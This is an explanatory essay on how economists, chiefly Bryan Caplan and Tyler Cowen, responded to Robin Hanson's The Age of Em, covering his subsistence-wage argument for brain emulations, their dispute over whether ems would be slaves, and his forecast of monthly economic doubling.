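# Economists' reactions to Robin Hanson's The Age of Em

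## What the book forecasts, and why wages fall to subsistence

In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, forecasts an economy in which computer copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson calls these copies ems, short for brain emulations, and expects most of them to earn barely enough to keep running. Two of his George Mason colleagues, Bryan Caplan and Tyler Cowen, responded on their blogs within weeks of publication, and he and Caplan kept arguing until a public debate in October.

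Hanson started a doctorate in social science at 34, after earning master's degrees in physics and philosophy and working on artificial intelligence at Lockheed, according to Wescott's (2016) profile in the Chronicle of Higher Education, *Is This Economist Too Far Ahead of His Time?* He had been thinking about ems for more than twenty years when the book came out. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) argued that cheap copying of minds would make wages fall while total wealth rose.

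### The scenario

To make an em, engineers scan a particular person's brain in enough detail to record its cells and their connections, then build a computer model that processes signals as the brain does. A good enough model behaves as the original person would. Hanson writes in the introduction to *The Age of Em* that one could "talk with it, and convince it to do useful jobs". The first scans destroy the brain, so the first people to become ems give up their bodies.

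Hanson guesses that this will happen within about a century, but the date is not his main interest. He assumes that ems are cheap and applies standard economics, physics and sociology to a world that contains them, usually with competitive markets and light regulation. He also assumes that brains remain poorly understood, so engineers can copy a mind and make small tweaks but cannot redesign it. Ems therefore stay recognisably human.

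Copying an em requires only a suitable computer. The copy starts with all the original's memories and skills, and the two then diverge. Many copies are what Hanson calls spurs, which do a task that takes a few hours and then either end or retire to run at a much slower speed. Most ems live and work in virtual reality, on hardware located in a few hot, dense cities.

Ems can run at very different speeds, from perhaps a million times slower than a biological human to a million times faster. The typical em runs near a thousand times human speed, so a career that feels like a hundred years to the em takes about five weeks of calendar time. The economy doubles about every month, an estimate Caplan thought absurd, but a month feels like more than eighty years to a typical em. The era may last only a year or two, and Hanson does not claim to know what would replace it. He writes that the era may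 feel like several millennia to typical ems, although at a thousand times human speed it would feel like about two at most.

### From cheap copies to low wages

Much of what Hanson forecasts about em life depends on his claim that an em's wage falls to roughly the cost of running it. That cost consists of computer hardware, energy, cooling, space and communication lines. Hanson calls pay at that level a subsistence wage because these things are the em's equivalent of food and shelter.

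The claim rests on three premises, the first of which is that copying a worker costs little. A human nurse takes two decades to raise and train, so when hospitals want more nurses, pay goes up and can stay up for years. Hospitals could add an em nurse by copying one onto a spare computer. If copies cost little more than the hardware they run on, the supply of workers can grow as fast as factories make computers, and no employer has to pay an em much more than it costs to run its computer.

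Enough ems must also be willing to let others copy them. Many people would hate to wake up as one of thousands of copies of themselves, made to do a job. But their reluctance would hardly matter, because copies of a single willing person could fill any number of jobs. Hanson expects most ems to descend from about a thousand people, the ones best suited to em jobs. Most of their copies would remember agreeing to their purpose before they were made.

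Finally, wages fall to subsistence only if ems do not organise to limit their own supply. A critic could challenge this condition, because Hanson expects most wages to go to those thousand or so clans, a clan being all the copies of one original person. He also expects the clans to know each other very well and to negotiate over labour as units, so they might be able to form a cartel. But each clan would be tempted to cheat, because it could fill every vacancy in a trade with its own copies by charging slightly less than the agreed wage.

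Governments might be able to keep wages above subsistence even if clans could not. Hanson agreed in an interview with Gizmodo that minimum-wage laws could force pay up. In the book, he concedes that strong global regulation of copying could also change the outcome, but he thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to achieve. His wage forecast therefore assumes that there is no such regulation.

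Hanson gave Gizmodo a formula for the wage in any one type of job. In symbols:

w = h + T/n + e

Here h is the cost of renting and running the hardware for one em brain, T is the cost of training an em for the job, and n is the number of trained copies who share that cost. The last term, e, is the extra payoff needed to get two productive ems to compete for the work. Two are enough because either could supply every worker the job needs. Hanson estimates that once engineers have scanned a thousand humans who compete for jobs, and have a thousand useful mental tweaks to apply, almost all wages will lie within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. "Subsistence" is therefore used loosely, since it includes wages of up to about four times an em's running costs.

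An example with invented numbers shows how competition lowers the wage. Suppose a biological accountant earns $50 an hour, and running an em for one subjective hour costs $1 in hardware and power. Training an em in accountancy costs $200,000, but a thousand copies of the trained em each work 2,000 hours, so training adds only ten cents an hour. The first em accountants can charge $45 and make a large profit. But a rival em that costs about a dollar an hour to run can still profit by charging $30, and the next by charging $10. The wage keeps falling until it is barely high enough to make entering the trade worthwhile. If a second supplier needs a margin of 40 cents an hour to enter, the wage settles at $1.50.

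Running the accountants faster would not help them. An em running twice as fast does twice the work but needs hardware that costs about twice as much, so each unit of work still costs about the same.

By the same arithmetic, wages would differ much less between trades. A good lawyer today earns far more than a janitor, in large part because good lawyers are scarce, but no kind of worker need be scarce in an em economy. If training an em lawyer costs $1 million, spread over the same two million hours of work, it adds 50 cents to the hourly wage. The lawyer then earns $1.90 an hour, and a janitor who needs no training earns $1.40. The difference pays for the training, and talent itself earns almost nothing extra. Hanson infers that employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do now, since lawyers would no longer cost so much more. Wealth could still be very unequal.

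Bill Woolsey, a reader commenting on Econlib (2016), where Caplan's posts appeared, asked what would keep em numbers growing. In the classic account of poor societies, sexual desire leads people to have children until wages fall so low that parents can only just replace themselves. Copying an em gives nobody that kind of pleasure, but profit can also keep numbers growing, since somebody gains by making another em as long as it earns more than it costs to run. Woolsey also asked why the humans in charge would let so many resources go into housing ems, which is harder to answer. Owners who preferred to spend their income on themselves could slow the building of computers. But this would not raise em living standards, because scarcer computers would rent for more and their owners would collect any rise in wages.

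### Humans without wages, but with capital

Biological humans cannot live on $1.50 an hour, which would be the going rate in most trades. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), Hanson responds to the usual argument that people displaced by machines move to the jobs they do relatively well. Machines have so far been very unlike people, he says, so each does many jobs better than the other. Ems are so similar to people that an em that is better at any one job is probably better at nearly all of them. He compares the situation to that of horses, which cars now outperform at almost every transport task.

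Wages need not fall from the start. Hanson's earlier paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* presents a formal growth model in which wages rise while computers do only a few jobs, because the computers make human labour more valuable. Once computers do most jobs, the effect of replacing workers can outweigh that benefit, and wages fall. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* later made a similar case for any technology that can replace human workers at every task, whether or not it copies a brain.

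Losing their wages would not by itself make humans poor. At the outset they own all the land, companies and patents from which the em economy grows. Many cheap, able workers make these assets more productive, so the owners' income can rise while their wages disappear. Hanson expects humans' share of world wealth to fall while their total wealth rises fast. If, to use invented numbers again, the economy grows sixteenfold while the human share drops from all of it to half, humans end up eight times richer.

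Even with wages at subsistence, Hanson expects them to make up a larger share of world income, because there are so many ems. But ems at subsistence spend most of their pay on computers, energy and cooling, and the humans who own shares in the suppliers receive part of that money.

All this applies to humans as a group. Someone with no savings and no job has no stake in the boom, so Hanson advises making sure that everyone has assets or insurance beforehand, since the transition could take as little as five years once it begins. Humans' stake in the boom also depends on ems respecting human property, which he calls only a reasonable hope.

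Caplan accepted that humans in this scenario would be rich, but complained that Hanson understated this. Hanson says the em era marginalises humans, much as industry marginalised foragers and subsistence farmers. Caplan answered in his list of criticisms on Econlib (2016) that nobody would call foragers and farmers marginalised if they owned 90% of the industrial world's assets. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that he had borrowed the language of his audiences, who minded humans no longer being at the centre of the action even when they understood that humans could "for a while own most of the em world". Caplan then asked on Econlib whether anyone should feel bad for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't personally assemble cars.

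Caplan seems to be right about the wording. He and Hanson were close on the substance, though "for a while" is a serious qualification in an era that lasts a year or two.

### What Caplan accepted

Caplan, a professor of economics at George Mason and the author of *The Myth of the Rational Voter*, accepted the core of the wage argument before the book appeared. In a post on Econlib, he said he almost completely agreed with Hanson that intelligent machines would vastly outnumber humans and earn only enough to subsist, while humans would continue to consume well above their own subsistence level.

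Caplan repeated the concession on the day of the book's release, in *What's Right in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (2016). He treats the Malthusian model as central to the book. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that wages fall to near subsistence when population can grow faster than output. Caplan writes that the model has been "a colossal failure for centuries" for biological humans, but that it finally applies once people can copy minds like software. He concedes only that cheap copying leads to low wages, and in the same post he describes some of Hanson's other claims as insane.

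Caplan also praised the book as "hard social science fiction", a term he credited from memory to Alex Tabarrok, another George Mason economist. Hard science fiction stays consistent with the known laws of physics, and Hanson tries to stay consistent with the known laws of social science. Caplan liked Hanson's case for studying the future as seriously as the past, and said nobody could accuse Hanson of wishful thinking.

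In *Do I think Robin Hanson's "Age of Em" actually will happen?* (2016), Cowen, who writes the blog Marginal Revolution with Tabarrok, called the book stimulating and wonderful but said he did not think its scenario would happen. None of his three reasons addresses the wage argument. Hanson is friends with these critics, and according to Wescott he has lunch a few times a week with a group of George Mason economists that includes Caplan, Cowen and Tabarrok. John Nye, another member of the group, said at one of those lunches that Hanson's fondness for generalisation leads to both good and crazy ideas.

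Caplan's praise appeared on 1 June 2016 and his ten criticisms about a week later. Hanson replied point by point, and Caplan answered by 13 June. Cowen's post and Hanson's response to it also appeared in June. Hanson then challenged Caplan to check five random pages of the book, which Caplan did. The quarrel then narrowed to whether ems would be docile slaves, as Hanson recounts in *Caplan Debate Status* on his blog Overcoming Bias, and it continued through July. On 17 October they met at the Soho Forum, a debate series in New York. Hanson defended the resolution that robots will eventually dominate the world and end humans' ability to earn wages, and Caplan opposed it.

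## Would ems be free workers or slaves?

Caplan agreed with Hanson about em wages but disagreed about how ems would live. Hanson describes ems who argue, form groups and make excuses much as people do now. Caplan asked in his June review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, why owners would not instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. He said that if owners did this and treated the copies as slaves, at least 90% of the book's details would be wrong, a remark Hanson quotes in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*.

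Hanson later summarised this as a claim that all ems would be "fully slaves with no human personality". Caplan could not remember writing anything so strong. His claim was that a large majority of ems would probably be "effectively slaves with little human personality". The paraphrase had some basis, since Caplan had said while checking five pages of the book that ems would have no personality "in a human sense". On 19 July he set out his reasoning in five steps:

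1. Most people would not see ems as human, so the law would not either.
2. Humans would at first control which brains they copied and what conditions the copies woke up in. Without moral or legal barriers they would follow self-interest, and slavery would be an option.
3. Morals and law aside, the only selfish reason not to treat workers as slaves is poor information about what each of them can do.
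4. Cheap copying supplies that information, because an owner can test a few dozen copies and apply the results to all the others.
5. Human control would last, because owners would breed ems for docility, as farmers breed animals, and docile ems would not organise a revolt.

### Sympathy and the law

Caplan thinks humans evolved empathy mainly to help them cooperate with other humans. People feel a little for other mammals, he argues, and would feel less for software. Hanson replies that he expects the first people to become ems, through early, destructive scans, to be well-paid volunteers at the peak of their careers, in a society that forbids slavery. He wrote on Overcoming Bias that either these people see ems as human and expect decent treatment, or someone has killed them against their will.

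This is a good objection to Caplan's picture of the first ems, but it doesn't show that later ems would be free. Hanson expects engineers to scan the most promising young children soon afterwards, and a child can hardly volunteer the way a successful lawyer can. He also concedes that attitudes to slavery might change. If the law came to allow slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector of the economy.

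In late July the two discussed their disagreement over lunch, and Hanson tried to state Caplan's view in terms Caplan would accept. In *My Caplan Turing Test* he traced this view to sympathy, including sympathy between people who have never met. Caplan accepted that starting point and then, on Econlib, graded nine of Hanson's predictions about what would follow if sympathy disappeared.

| Without sympathy, according to Hanson's summary | Caplan's grade | Caplan's comment |
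|---|---|---|
| Courts would often favour different parties | Correct | None |
| Free workers would more often face harsh evaluation, punishment and firing | Partly correct | Managers are squeamish about acting on what they know |
| Firms would know much better who was doing good work | Partly correct | Less squeamish managers would want to know more |
| The US would invade and enslave Canada tomorrow | Incorrect | There are also prudential reasons not to |
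| Victors would enslave the losers of most wars | Partly correct | Most wars don't end in abject defeat |
| Modern slaves would earn their owners much more than they would earn as free workers | Correct | The threat to quit greatly affects who gets the money |
| Owners would have treated domestic, artisan and city slaves much more harshly | Partly correct | Sympathy protected domestic slaves, but poor information protected the others |
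| Fewer slaves would have gained freedom by gift or purchase | Partly correct | Sympathy explains most gifts, but letting slaves earn money could also pay |
| Most people today would be slaves | Incorrect | That would take many major wars ending in abject defeat |

Hanson had also assumed that Caplan expected people to treat ems about as harshly as they treat other mammals. Caplan expected worse treatment, closer to how people treat videogame characters. He cited episodes of *The Twilight Zone* in which people's attitudes change as soon as they learn that a human-looking character is a machine. Kenny, a reader, objected that fiction is very weak evidence and doubted that people would be so harsh to machines that could beg for their lives and contact their government representatives.

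Hanson thinks sympathy matters much less than Caplan does. He reads the law and economics literature as showing that efficiency usually decides who wins in court, and that sympathy has a real but minor influence. He also thinks owners treated slaves in complex jobs less harshly because harshness would not have earned them much more. If he is right, slavery might be a poor investment even for an owner who felt nothing for ems.

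### Pain as a motive

Hanson had argued in June that threats of pain are useful only for the most routine physical work, and that employers who want creativity, careful thought or initiative mostly use other incentives. Since owners would copy exceptional workers, he thought ems were best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, who are not motivated by pain.

Caplan replied to Hanson that these studies cover workers who are free to quit, so an employer who terrorises them loses them. He argued that terror works on people who can't leave, even for complex tasks, and cited the Soviet scientists who built Stalin's nuclear bomb "in the shadow of death". Hanson had noted that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for their productivity. Caplan agreed, but said the camps existed mainly to crush enemies rather than to maximise output.

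Caplan is right about the limits of the studies. But the Soviet bomb is weaker evidence than he suggests, because it is one case with no comparison. American scientists who were free to resign had already built a bomb in about three years, and the Soviet scientists had spies' reports on that design to work from. John Hare, an Econlib reader, described employing a prisoner on work release who could not safely disagree with him, because even a baseless complaint would have sent the man back to jail. The man was more productive when he later worked for Hare as a free employee. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that fear could damage skilled work by keeping workers from telling the boss about mistakes.

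Caplan's more original point is that em owners could find out how much their slaves are able to produce. Historical slave owners often offered rewards as well as threats, and he thinks they did so because they could not tell what each slave was capable of. An owner who threatened to execute everyone whose output fell below the 90th percentile would have to kill nine slaves in ten to carry out the threat. An em owner could avoid this by giving a few dozen copies of an em life-or-death incentives, recording what they achieve, and then demanding the same of every other copy under threat of "horrible pain".

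Peter McCluskey, another reader, replied that this works only if tasks stay much the same over long periods of em time. If a human owner checks an em's work once a day in human time, an em running at a thousand times human speed goes nearly three subjective years between checks. McCluskey compared such an em to a sailor on the longest voyages of past centuries. He expected a company under such slow human control to lose to any rival that gave its em managers more discretion.

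Owners of ems could appoint fast ems as overseers, but plantation owners had trouble with their overseers. Hanson described the problem in a later post, *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, after reading a collection of advice slave owners gave each other in the mid-1800s. Owners could see a good harvest more easily than long-term harm to the slaves, so overseers were tempted to drive slaves too hard. Hanson also got the impression that most threats of pain had little to do with making slaves work harder. Owners tended to ask similar hours and effort of all slaves of the same age, sex and health, and beat them for breaking rules about sleep, clothes, cooking or church.

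This doesn't look like an efficient way to get the most out of each worker. Caplan could answer that the owners didn't know what each slave was capable of, whereas copying ems would reveal this. Hanson concluded that a more competitive future would contain more slave-like lives if such close management is efficient, and fewer if dominant groups impose it mainly to display their dominance.

### Would owners want docile workers?

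Owners who could find naturally obedient ems would have less need to inflict pain. Caplan argued that docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources on scaring them. He noted that owners used to send rebellious slaves to "breakers", who made them compliant. Copying an obedient brain would achieve the same result more quickly.

Hanson replied on 28 July that docility could be such a high priority only if rebellions were frequent and costly. Slaves would then be at a disadvantage to free workers, either because they rebelled or because owners had to choose them for obedience at the expense of other qualities. Docility also wouldn't reduce the wage bill much. As a reader of Overcoming Bias pointed out, ems must accept the market rate or not exist, so the wage they would like makes no difference.

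Hanson found no direct data on docility in slaves. In personality research, he found that docility belongs to a trait called passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and also with agreeableness and low openness. Of these, only agreeableness suggests higher productivity in most jobs. Slave prices in the American South give Caplan a little support, because buyers paid more when the seller guaranteed that a slave would not run away. They also paid more for artisan skills.

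These averages may not matter much for ems. An owner who wants docile engineers needs to find only one brilliant and obedient engineer, since copies of that person can fill every post. Hanson's evidence about typical workers therefore does little to weaken Caplan's selection argument, unless obedience itself makes people worse at the work.

But obedient people can still have plenty of human personality. Hanson noted on Overcoming Bias that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, and that workers in rich countries now accept being ranked and explicitly dominated at work far more than most foragers or farmers would have. Historians can still understand all these people by analogy with people today. A devoted servant can fall out with a colleague or grieve for a friend. Caplan gives reasons for owners to choose compliant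 people, but much weaker reasons to think those people would lack ordinary human reactions.

### Debt instead of ownership

Caplan had told Hanson to read the literature on the economics of slavery. Hanson did, and by early July he had published a summary, *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog. He treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as separate rights, which an owner and a worker can divide in four main ways.

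Under full control, the owner holds all three rights and threatens pain to force specific actions, as in a silver mine or a cotton field. Under mixed control, the worker decides many details of the job, rarely suffers pain, and keeps some income or status. This was more common for domestic slaves and slaves in complex jobs, some of whom eventually bought their freedom. Under debt, the worker owes a fixed sum or a share of income but is mostly free to choose a job and a home. Many slaves in Southern cities worked on similar terms. Under ransom, the owner sells the rights back to the worker and the worker's associates, who often borrow the money.

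Hanson thinks full control is inefficient for most em jobs because the jobs are complex. Suppose an investor pays to create and train a copy, then collects a fixed repayment from its wages. The em keeps anything it earns beyond that, so it has a reason to work well and look for a better job, and the investor doesn't need to supervise it. Slavery would add little to the investor's return and would hurt motivation, so he concludes that "debt should be good enough." He concedes that full control might be profitable in some parts of a very large economy, and that it would become easier to monitor ems and stop them escaping. An em that ran short of money could also run more slowly while remaining free.

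Part of this disagreement may be about the word "slave". Hanson says that about 0.3% of the world's people are slaves today, mostly through debt bondage. He would call an em that owes most of its wages to whoever paid for its creation a debtor, but Caplan might well call it "effectively" a slave. The practical difference is whether the em can change jobs and whether the creditor can hurt it.

Hanson also argued from history that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put their share at about 10% in the Roman Empire and the American South. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, the economic historian Bradley A. Hansen (2016) said he had no idea what an em was, but corrected the figure for the South. Slaves made up about 39% of the population of the eleven Confederate states, ranging from 25% in Tennessee to 57% in South Carolina.

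The correction weakens Hanson's case. Slaves were still a minority in most of these states, but South Carolina shows that they could be a majority where the crops and the law favoured it. Hanson had also said more broadly in June that most people in history haven't been slaves. But that includes foragers, who kept no slaves, and people protected by modern bans, so it is little evidence of what owners would do where slavery was legal and profitable.

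Bradley Hansen had three other complaints. Hanson had said that white men fathered only 1–2% of slave babies and that "the sex story is overrated". Some estimates are that low, but as many as 10% of former slaves told African-American interviewers that their father was white. Bradley Hansen also knew of no historian who equates slavery with indentured servitude, as Hanson seemed to do. Hanson had also suggested that failures in credit markets might explain why Southern owners did not convert slaves into debtors, but historians have described well-developed credit markets that helped planters buy slaves. Evidence that planters could borrow doesn't show that slaves could have, so Hanson's suggestion could still be right. But it makes his other explanation, that full control was especially productive on plantations, more likely.

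### Is a worker at subsistence worth owning?

A commenter under Hanson's summary raised a different objection to slavery, based on a model by the MIT economist Evsey Domar. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, asked why Russian peasants, who were free before 1550, were serfs a hundred years later. Land was plentiful, so a landowner had to pay a hired man about as much as he could make on his own farm, which left the landowner almost nothing. Landowners could live off the peasants' work only if the peasants could not leave. Domar argued that any two of free land, free peasants and non-working landowners can exist together, but not all three.

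In a crowded economy the logic runs the other way. Domar's condition for an owner to gain by freeing his slaves is:

Pf − Ps > Wf − Ws

Here Pf and Ps are what a free worker and a slave produce, Wf is the free wage, and Ws is the cost of keeping a slave, including extra supervision. As population grows, the free wage falls towards subsistence and the right-hand side shrinks towards zero. Domar wrote that "the ownership of human beings becomes pointless" at this point. An owner gains nothing from slavery unless slaves produce more than free workers.

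This is a serious problem for Caplan. He thinks modern slaves would be very profitable because they could not threaten to quit, but that threat is worth little to a worker whose best alternative wage barely covers upkeep. In lecture notes he posted on Econlib (2012), Caplan explained that slaves have a positive price because the owner keeps the difference between the market wage and the cost of upkeep. A commenter, gwern, pointed out that population growth would eventually remove that difference, and with it any reason to keep slaves. Caplan accepts that em wages fall to about subsistence, so to show that slavery would still be profitable, he has to show that terror or docility raises output, which is the part of his case with the least evidence.

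The test is less decisive if wages stay somewhat above cost. The commenter under Hanson's post imagined ems earning 0.1% more than subsistence, so that even trivial monitoring costs would use up the gain from owning them. But Hanson's loose sense of "subsistence" allows a larger gap. The em accountant, for example, earns $1.50 an hour and costs $1.10 to run and train. An owner could keep the 40-cent difference, so slavery would be profitable if lost output and supervision together cost less than that. If the wage were $4 at the same cost, the owner could keep up to $2.90.

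Domar did not think economics alone determined whether workers were free. Labour became scarce in England after the Black Death, yet serfdom did not return, and he turned to politics to explain why. The general link between scarce labour and coercion has firmer support. Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right*, used data from 1757 on 11,349 Bohemian serf villages and found that coercion was greater where there was more land per worker.

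By Domar's reasoning, the temptation to enslave ems is greatest at the start, before competition has pushed wages down. The first em accountants can charge nearly as much as a human, so an owner who kept their wages would make a fortune. Domar also warned that serfdom can last long after its original cause has gone, and that owners may keep slaves for prestige or because they are more reliable than hired workers. Hanson's early ems would therefore depend heavily on the laws against slavery that he assumes are in force when the first volunteers are scanned.

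## Is it a sound forecast?

Cowen thought ems would never arrive. Caplan mostly granted the technology but attacked Hanson's account of what would follow. Hanson cared far more about Caplan's criticism. In *My Questions For Bryan*, he asked critics to judge him less on how likely the scenario was than on how well he had applied standard academic theory to it.

### Will ems arrive?

On Marginal Revolution, Cowen admitted that his three reasons for doubting ems were "a sort of punting", because each defers to somebody else's judgement.

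Cowen began with neuroscientists. He knows a few experts in the field, and none has ever mentioned that uploaded brain scans might become the dominant form of civilisation. The profession as a whole seemed to him unconvinced, and mostly not even thinking about the idea.

Cowen's second reason answers a possible reply, that people who predict ems often know some computer science and physics as well as neuroscience, and so may think they understand the question better than the specialists. He argues that claiming expertise in more fields doesn't bring anyone closer to the truth unless they can convince the specialists in those fields. He didn't see that happening, and he didn't believe neuroscience was too corrupt or politicised for its specialists to listen. He did see the "Em partisans" sharing an early love of science fiction.

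Finally, Cowen looked at market prices, which he says Hanson regards as the best arbiter of truth. He argued that investors who expected an upheaval within a century should already be pricing hundred-year bonds differently. He also did not see speculators bidding up energy companies or future em makers the way they bid up internet grocers in 1999.

Hanson answered in two posts. In *Tyler Says Never Ems*, he accepted neuroscientists as experts mainly on how hard it is to scan brain cells and model them on computers. He also saw little point in waiting for philosophers to settle their debates about the mind before working out what ems would do. In *Unauthorized Topics*, he suggested that the silence Cowen had noticed arose because academics avoid serious opinions on a topic until "the proper prestigious people" have authorised it. He added that Cowen must have spent too long around media pundits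 if he expected a buzz about events centuries away.

This may well explain why neuroscientists don't talk about ems, but it gives no reason to think they privately agree with Hanson. At least one did agree, however. A commenter under Hanson's first reply, apparently Daniel Levitin, the neuroscientist who reviewed the book for the Wall Street Journal, wrote that ems were a matter of "when, not if" and that most neuroscientists would say the same. He disagreed with Hanson only about the timing. Cowen had quoted Levitin's review as proof that the book was good.

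Cowen's point about specialists is harder to dismiss, because Hanson had proposed much the same test himself. He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that he hoped experts in each field would read the book and say publicly that it was mostly a reasonable use of their field's basic results. Few had done so by June, though the book had been out for only weeks.

The bond argument is weaker than it looks, because investors put little value on money due many decades from now. If a hundred-year bond pays 4% a year and trades at face value, the payments due after year 90 make up only about 3% of its price. If investors saw a 10% chance that ems would make those payments worthless, the price would fall by about 0.3%, too little to distinguish from ordinary movements. Payments due after year 30 make up almost a third of the price, so bonds are much better evidence about ems arriving soon.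 Cowen, writing without the book to hand, remembered Hanson expecting ems "reasonably soon", but Hanson's guess was about a century.

The political scientist Henry Farrell agreed with Cowen that ems won't happen, but for different reasons. In *The Age of Em Won't Happen*, Farrell (2016) doubts that social science can make specific predictions at all, and he doesn't discuss brain scanning. He reads Hanson as assuming that social change is a kind of evolution that quickly finds the most efficient arrangement. Farrell thinks that firms often come to resemble each other because of politics, or because people copy others like themselves, and that evolution finds new arrangements haltingly and in unexpected ways. He follows the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner in thinking that scholars can identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures, but can't say which future will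 happen.

If that is right, Hanson's book serves much the same purpose as good science fiction, and Farrell says this is why he found it valuable. He also recommends a rival vision in Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, where copied minds are everywhere, but the techniques that create them can also reshape and break them, which leads to a vast hierarchy of exploitation instead of a labour market. Farrell couldn't find a consistent answer in Hanson's book to whether ems are free agents or slaves.

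Neel Krishnaswami, commenting under Farrell's post, extended the point about reshaping minds. Economists usually take people's wants as given and study how they pursue them, so much of their method stops being useful if an owner can write an em's wants directly. Hanson's defence is his assumption that people will be able to copy minds well before they can redesign them. Much of the book therefore depends on the order in which these two technologies arrive, which economics is little help in predicting.

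### Could an economy double every month?

In his June review, now on Bet On It, Caplan called monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". At that rate, the economy would reach 4,096 times its starting size in a year. The world economy now grows a little under 5% a year, doubling about every 15 years.

The first of Hanson's two arguments for the estimate starts from 3D printers that can make about half of their own parts in three days. A printer could copy itself in a week if the other half could be made as quickly, or in five weeks if those parts took ten times as long. He infers that today's manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months.

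This matters because factories in an em economy would in effect make workers as well as machines. The simplest growth model would then give:

g = s × Y/K

Here g is the growth rate, s is the share of output that goes into new equipment, Y is yearly output, and K is the value of all equipment and buildings, including the computers that ems run on. In a rich country K is worth very roughly three years of output. At that ratio, even an economy that reinvested everything would grow by about a third a year and double in about two years. To double every month, it would have to reinvest everything and get by with equipment and buildings worth only about six weeks of output. A printer that copies itself in five weeks would be good enough, but everything else in the economy, from power stations to chip factories, would have to be as well.

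Hanson's other argument comes from history. In a later talk, he said that the forager economy doubled about every quarter of a million years, the farming economy about every thousand, and the industrial economy every 15 years. Farming therefore made growth about 250 times faster, and industry made it nearly 70 times faster again. Another jump of either size would cut the doubling time to roughly three to twelve weeks. In the book, Hanson gets one week to one month by the same method, so the result depends heavily on the starting figures. He calls this a weak clue, but one of the few available. It is weak mainly because there have been only two such jumps.

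Caplan replied that growth would run into bottlenecks. He argued that something as simple as zoning could slow it enormously, and that even the friendliest governments have plenty of rules, especially for technologies that threaten people in power. Natural resources and good locations would also run short. If ems were bad at any crucial task, biological humans would have to do it at their usual speed.

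Hanson replied on Overcoming Bias that people could have said the same before farming or industry. He argued that obstacles probably delayed both, but people eventually overcame them. He added that a city or nation that cleared the way for ems might quickly come to dominate the world. He suspected Caplan would have given very low odds to manned flight in 1850.

Caplan replied to Hanson that people were already flying in 1850, presumably thinking of balloons. His more serious answer was that monthly doubling requires people to overcome "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", since faster change runs into more obstacles. He could believe in a 1% chance of ems within a century, although days earlier he had called the age of em "astronomically unlikely". But if ems did arrive, he thought one in a million was a generous estimate of the chance that they would lead to monthly doubling. He predicted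 that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would side with him, and doubted that Hanson could find one without ties to futurism or science fiction who considered the forecast plausible.

Caplan had no survey to support his 95% figure, though he may well have been right about his profession. Hanson wrote on Overcoming Bias that Caplan seemed to accept that standard growth models allow much faster growth once factories can make substitutes for workers. Caplan objected that Hanson applied those models mechanically to a situation they were never designed for.

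Energy could be one severe bottleneck. Humanity uses roughly 20 trillion watts. If energy use grew in step with output, a year of monthly doubling would raise it to about 80,000 trillion watts, about as much power as the Earth's surface absorbs from the sun. Ems might use energy far more efficiently than people do, and output can grow in value without using more power. But ems would need enormous energy savings to keep doubling output every month for even a year. One of Hanson's readers made a similar estimate from cement production and concluded that within about two years ems would be building a shell of solar collectors around the sun.

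Caplan's own forecast is also bold. He wrote that he would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's growth rate, and in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* he says the economy will "never double in size annually, much less monthly". Yet China grew by about 10% a year for three decades, despite zoning, regulation and workers who took two decades to raise. China could borrow technology from richer countries, which the world as a whole cannot do. Even so, a world that can manufacture skilled workers should be able to grow faster than 10% a year, even if it falls far short of the 4,096-fold annual increase that monthly doubling implies.

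So monthly doubling looks much too fast, and one in a million looks much too confident. Hanson could drop monthly doubling and still predict low wages, which depend on cheap copying, but he would have to change his timeline. If the economy doubled once a year, the growth he expects in a year or two would take 12 to 24 years, and biological humans would have far more time to respond.

### Scoring the rest of the book

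Hanson makes hundreds of forecasts, and he worried that readers who heard about a few bad ones would dismiss the rest. So he asked Caplan to imagine giving the same task to a random sample of tenured social science professors, who would each apply simple, widely accepted theories to the em scenario and make as many forecasts as those theories could support. Hanson asked where he would rank among them for accuracy and for number of forecasts.

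Caplan (2016) ranked Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy and the 99th, or even the 99.9th, for number. He said that everything depended on which people get emulated, and that academics have no simple standard theory of this. He wished Hanson had spent much more time defending his foundations, as Hanson had in an earlier paper on futarchy, his proposal to let betting markets guide government policy.

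The 20th percentile is an odd score to give for that reason, because it means that about four in five professors would do better than Hanson at the same task. If no standard theory settles whom to copy, the other professors would be guessing too, and Caplan doesn't explain why most of them would guess docile ems. Hanson replied that he couldn't see how most of the details depended on docility, at least within the normal human range. For example, traffic would still limit the size of cities, and it would still be profitable to train a few ems and copy them many times.

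Hanson challenged Caplan to check this by looking at five random pages. In *Hanson's Predictions*, Caplan used a random number generator to pick pages 189, 216, 241, 304 and 336 from three of the book's six parts, those on economics, organisation and sociology. He quoted 23 passages and commented on each. He wasn't sure how to score the result, but said he was now inclined to call Hanson "only 80% wrong".

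Hanson did his own count on Overcoming Bias. He left out four passages: one that Caplan said he couldn't follow, one where they disagreed about the word "participate", and two that he thought Caplan had misread. Of the remaining 19, Caplan had accepted seven and rejected 12 (63%).

| Caplan's response | Passages | Example of what Hanson forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts it | 7 | Firms can copy their best teams whole and displace weaker rivals |
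| Rejects it because ems would be docile | 6 | Ems never get physically sick, so they may plead mental illness to escape social duties |
| Rejects it because humans would hold the wealth | 2 | Humans' share of total wealth becomes small |
| Rejects it for other reasons | 4 | Good computer design can protect ems from theft and disease |
| Not in Hanson's count | 4 | Most ems live in a few huge cities, which merge with nations |

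Half of the 12 rejections come from Caplan's view that ems would be "robot-like". Hanson says that without those, Caplan would have scored him as only 31% wrong. That figure is six out of 19, which holds only if Caplan would otherwise have accepted all six disputed passages. Without those six passages, Caplan rejected six of the remaining 13, or 46%.

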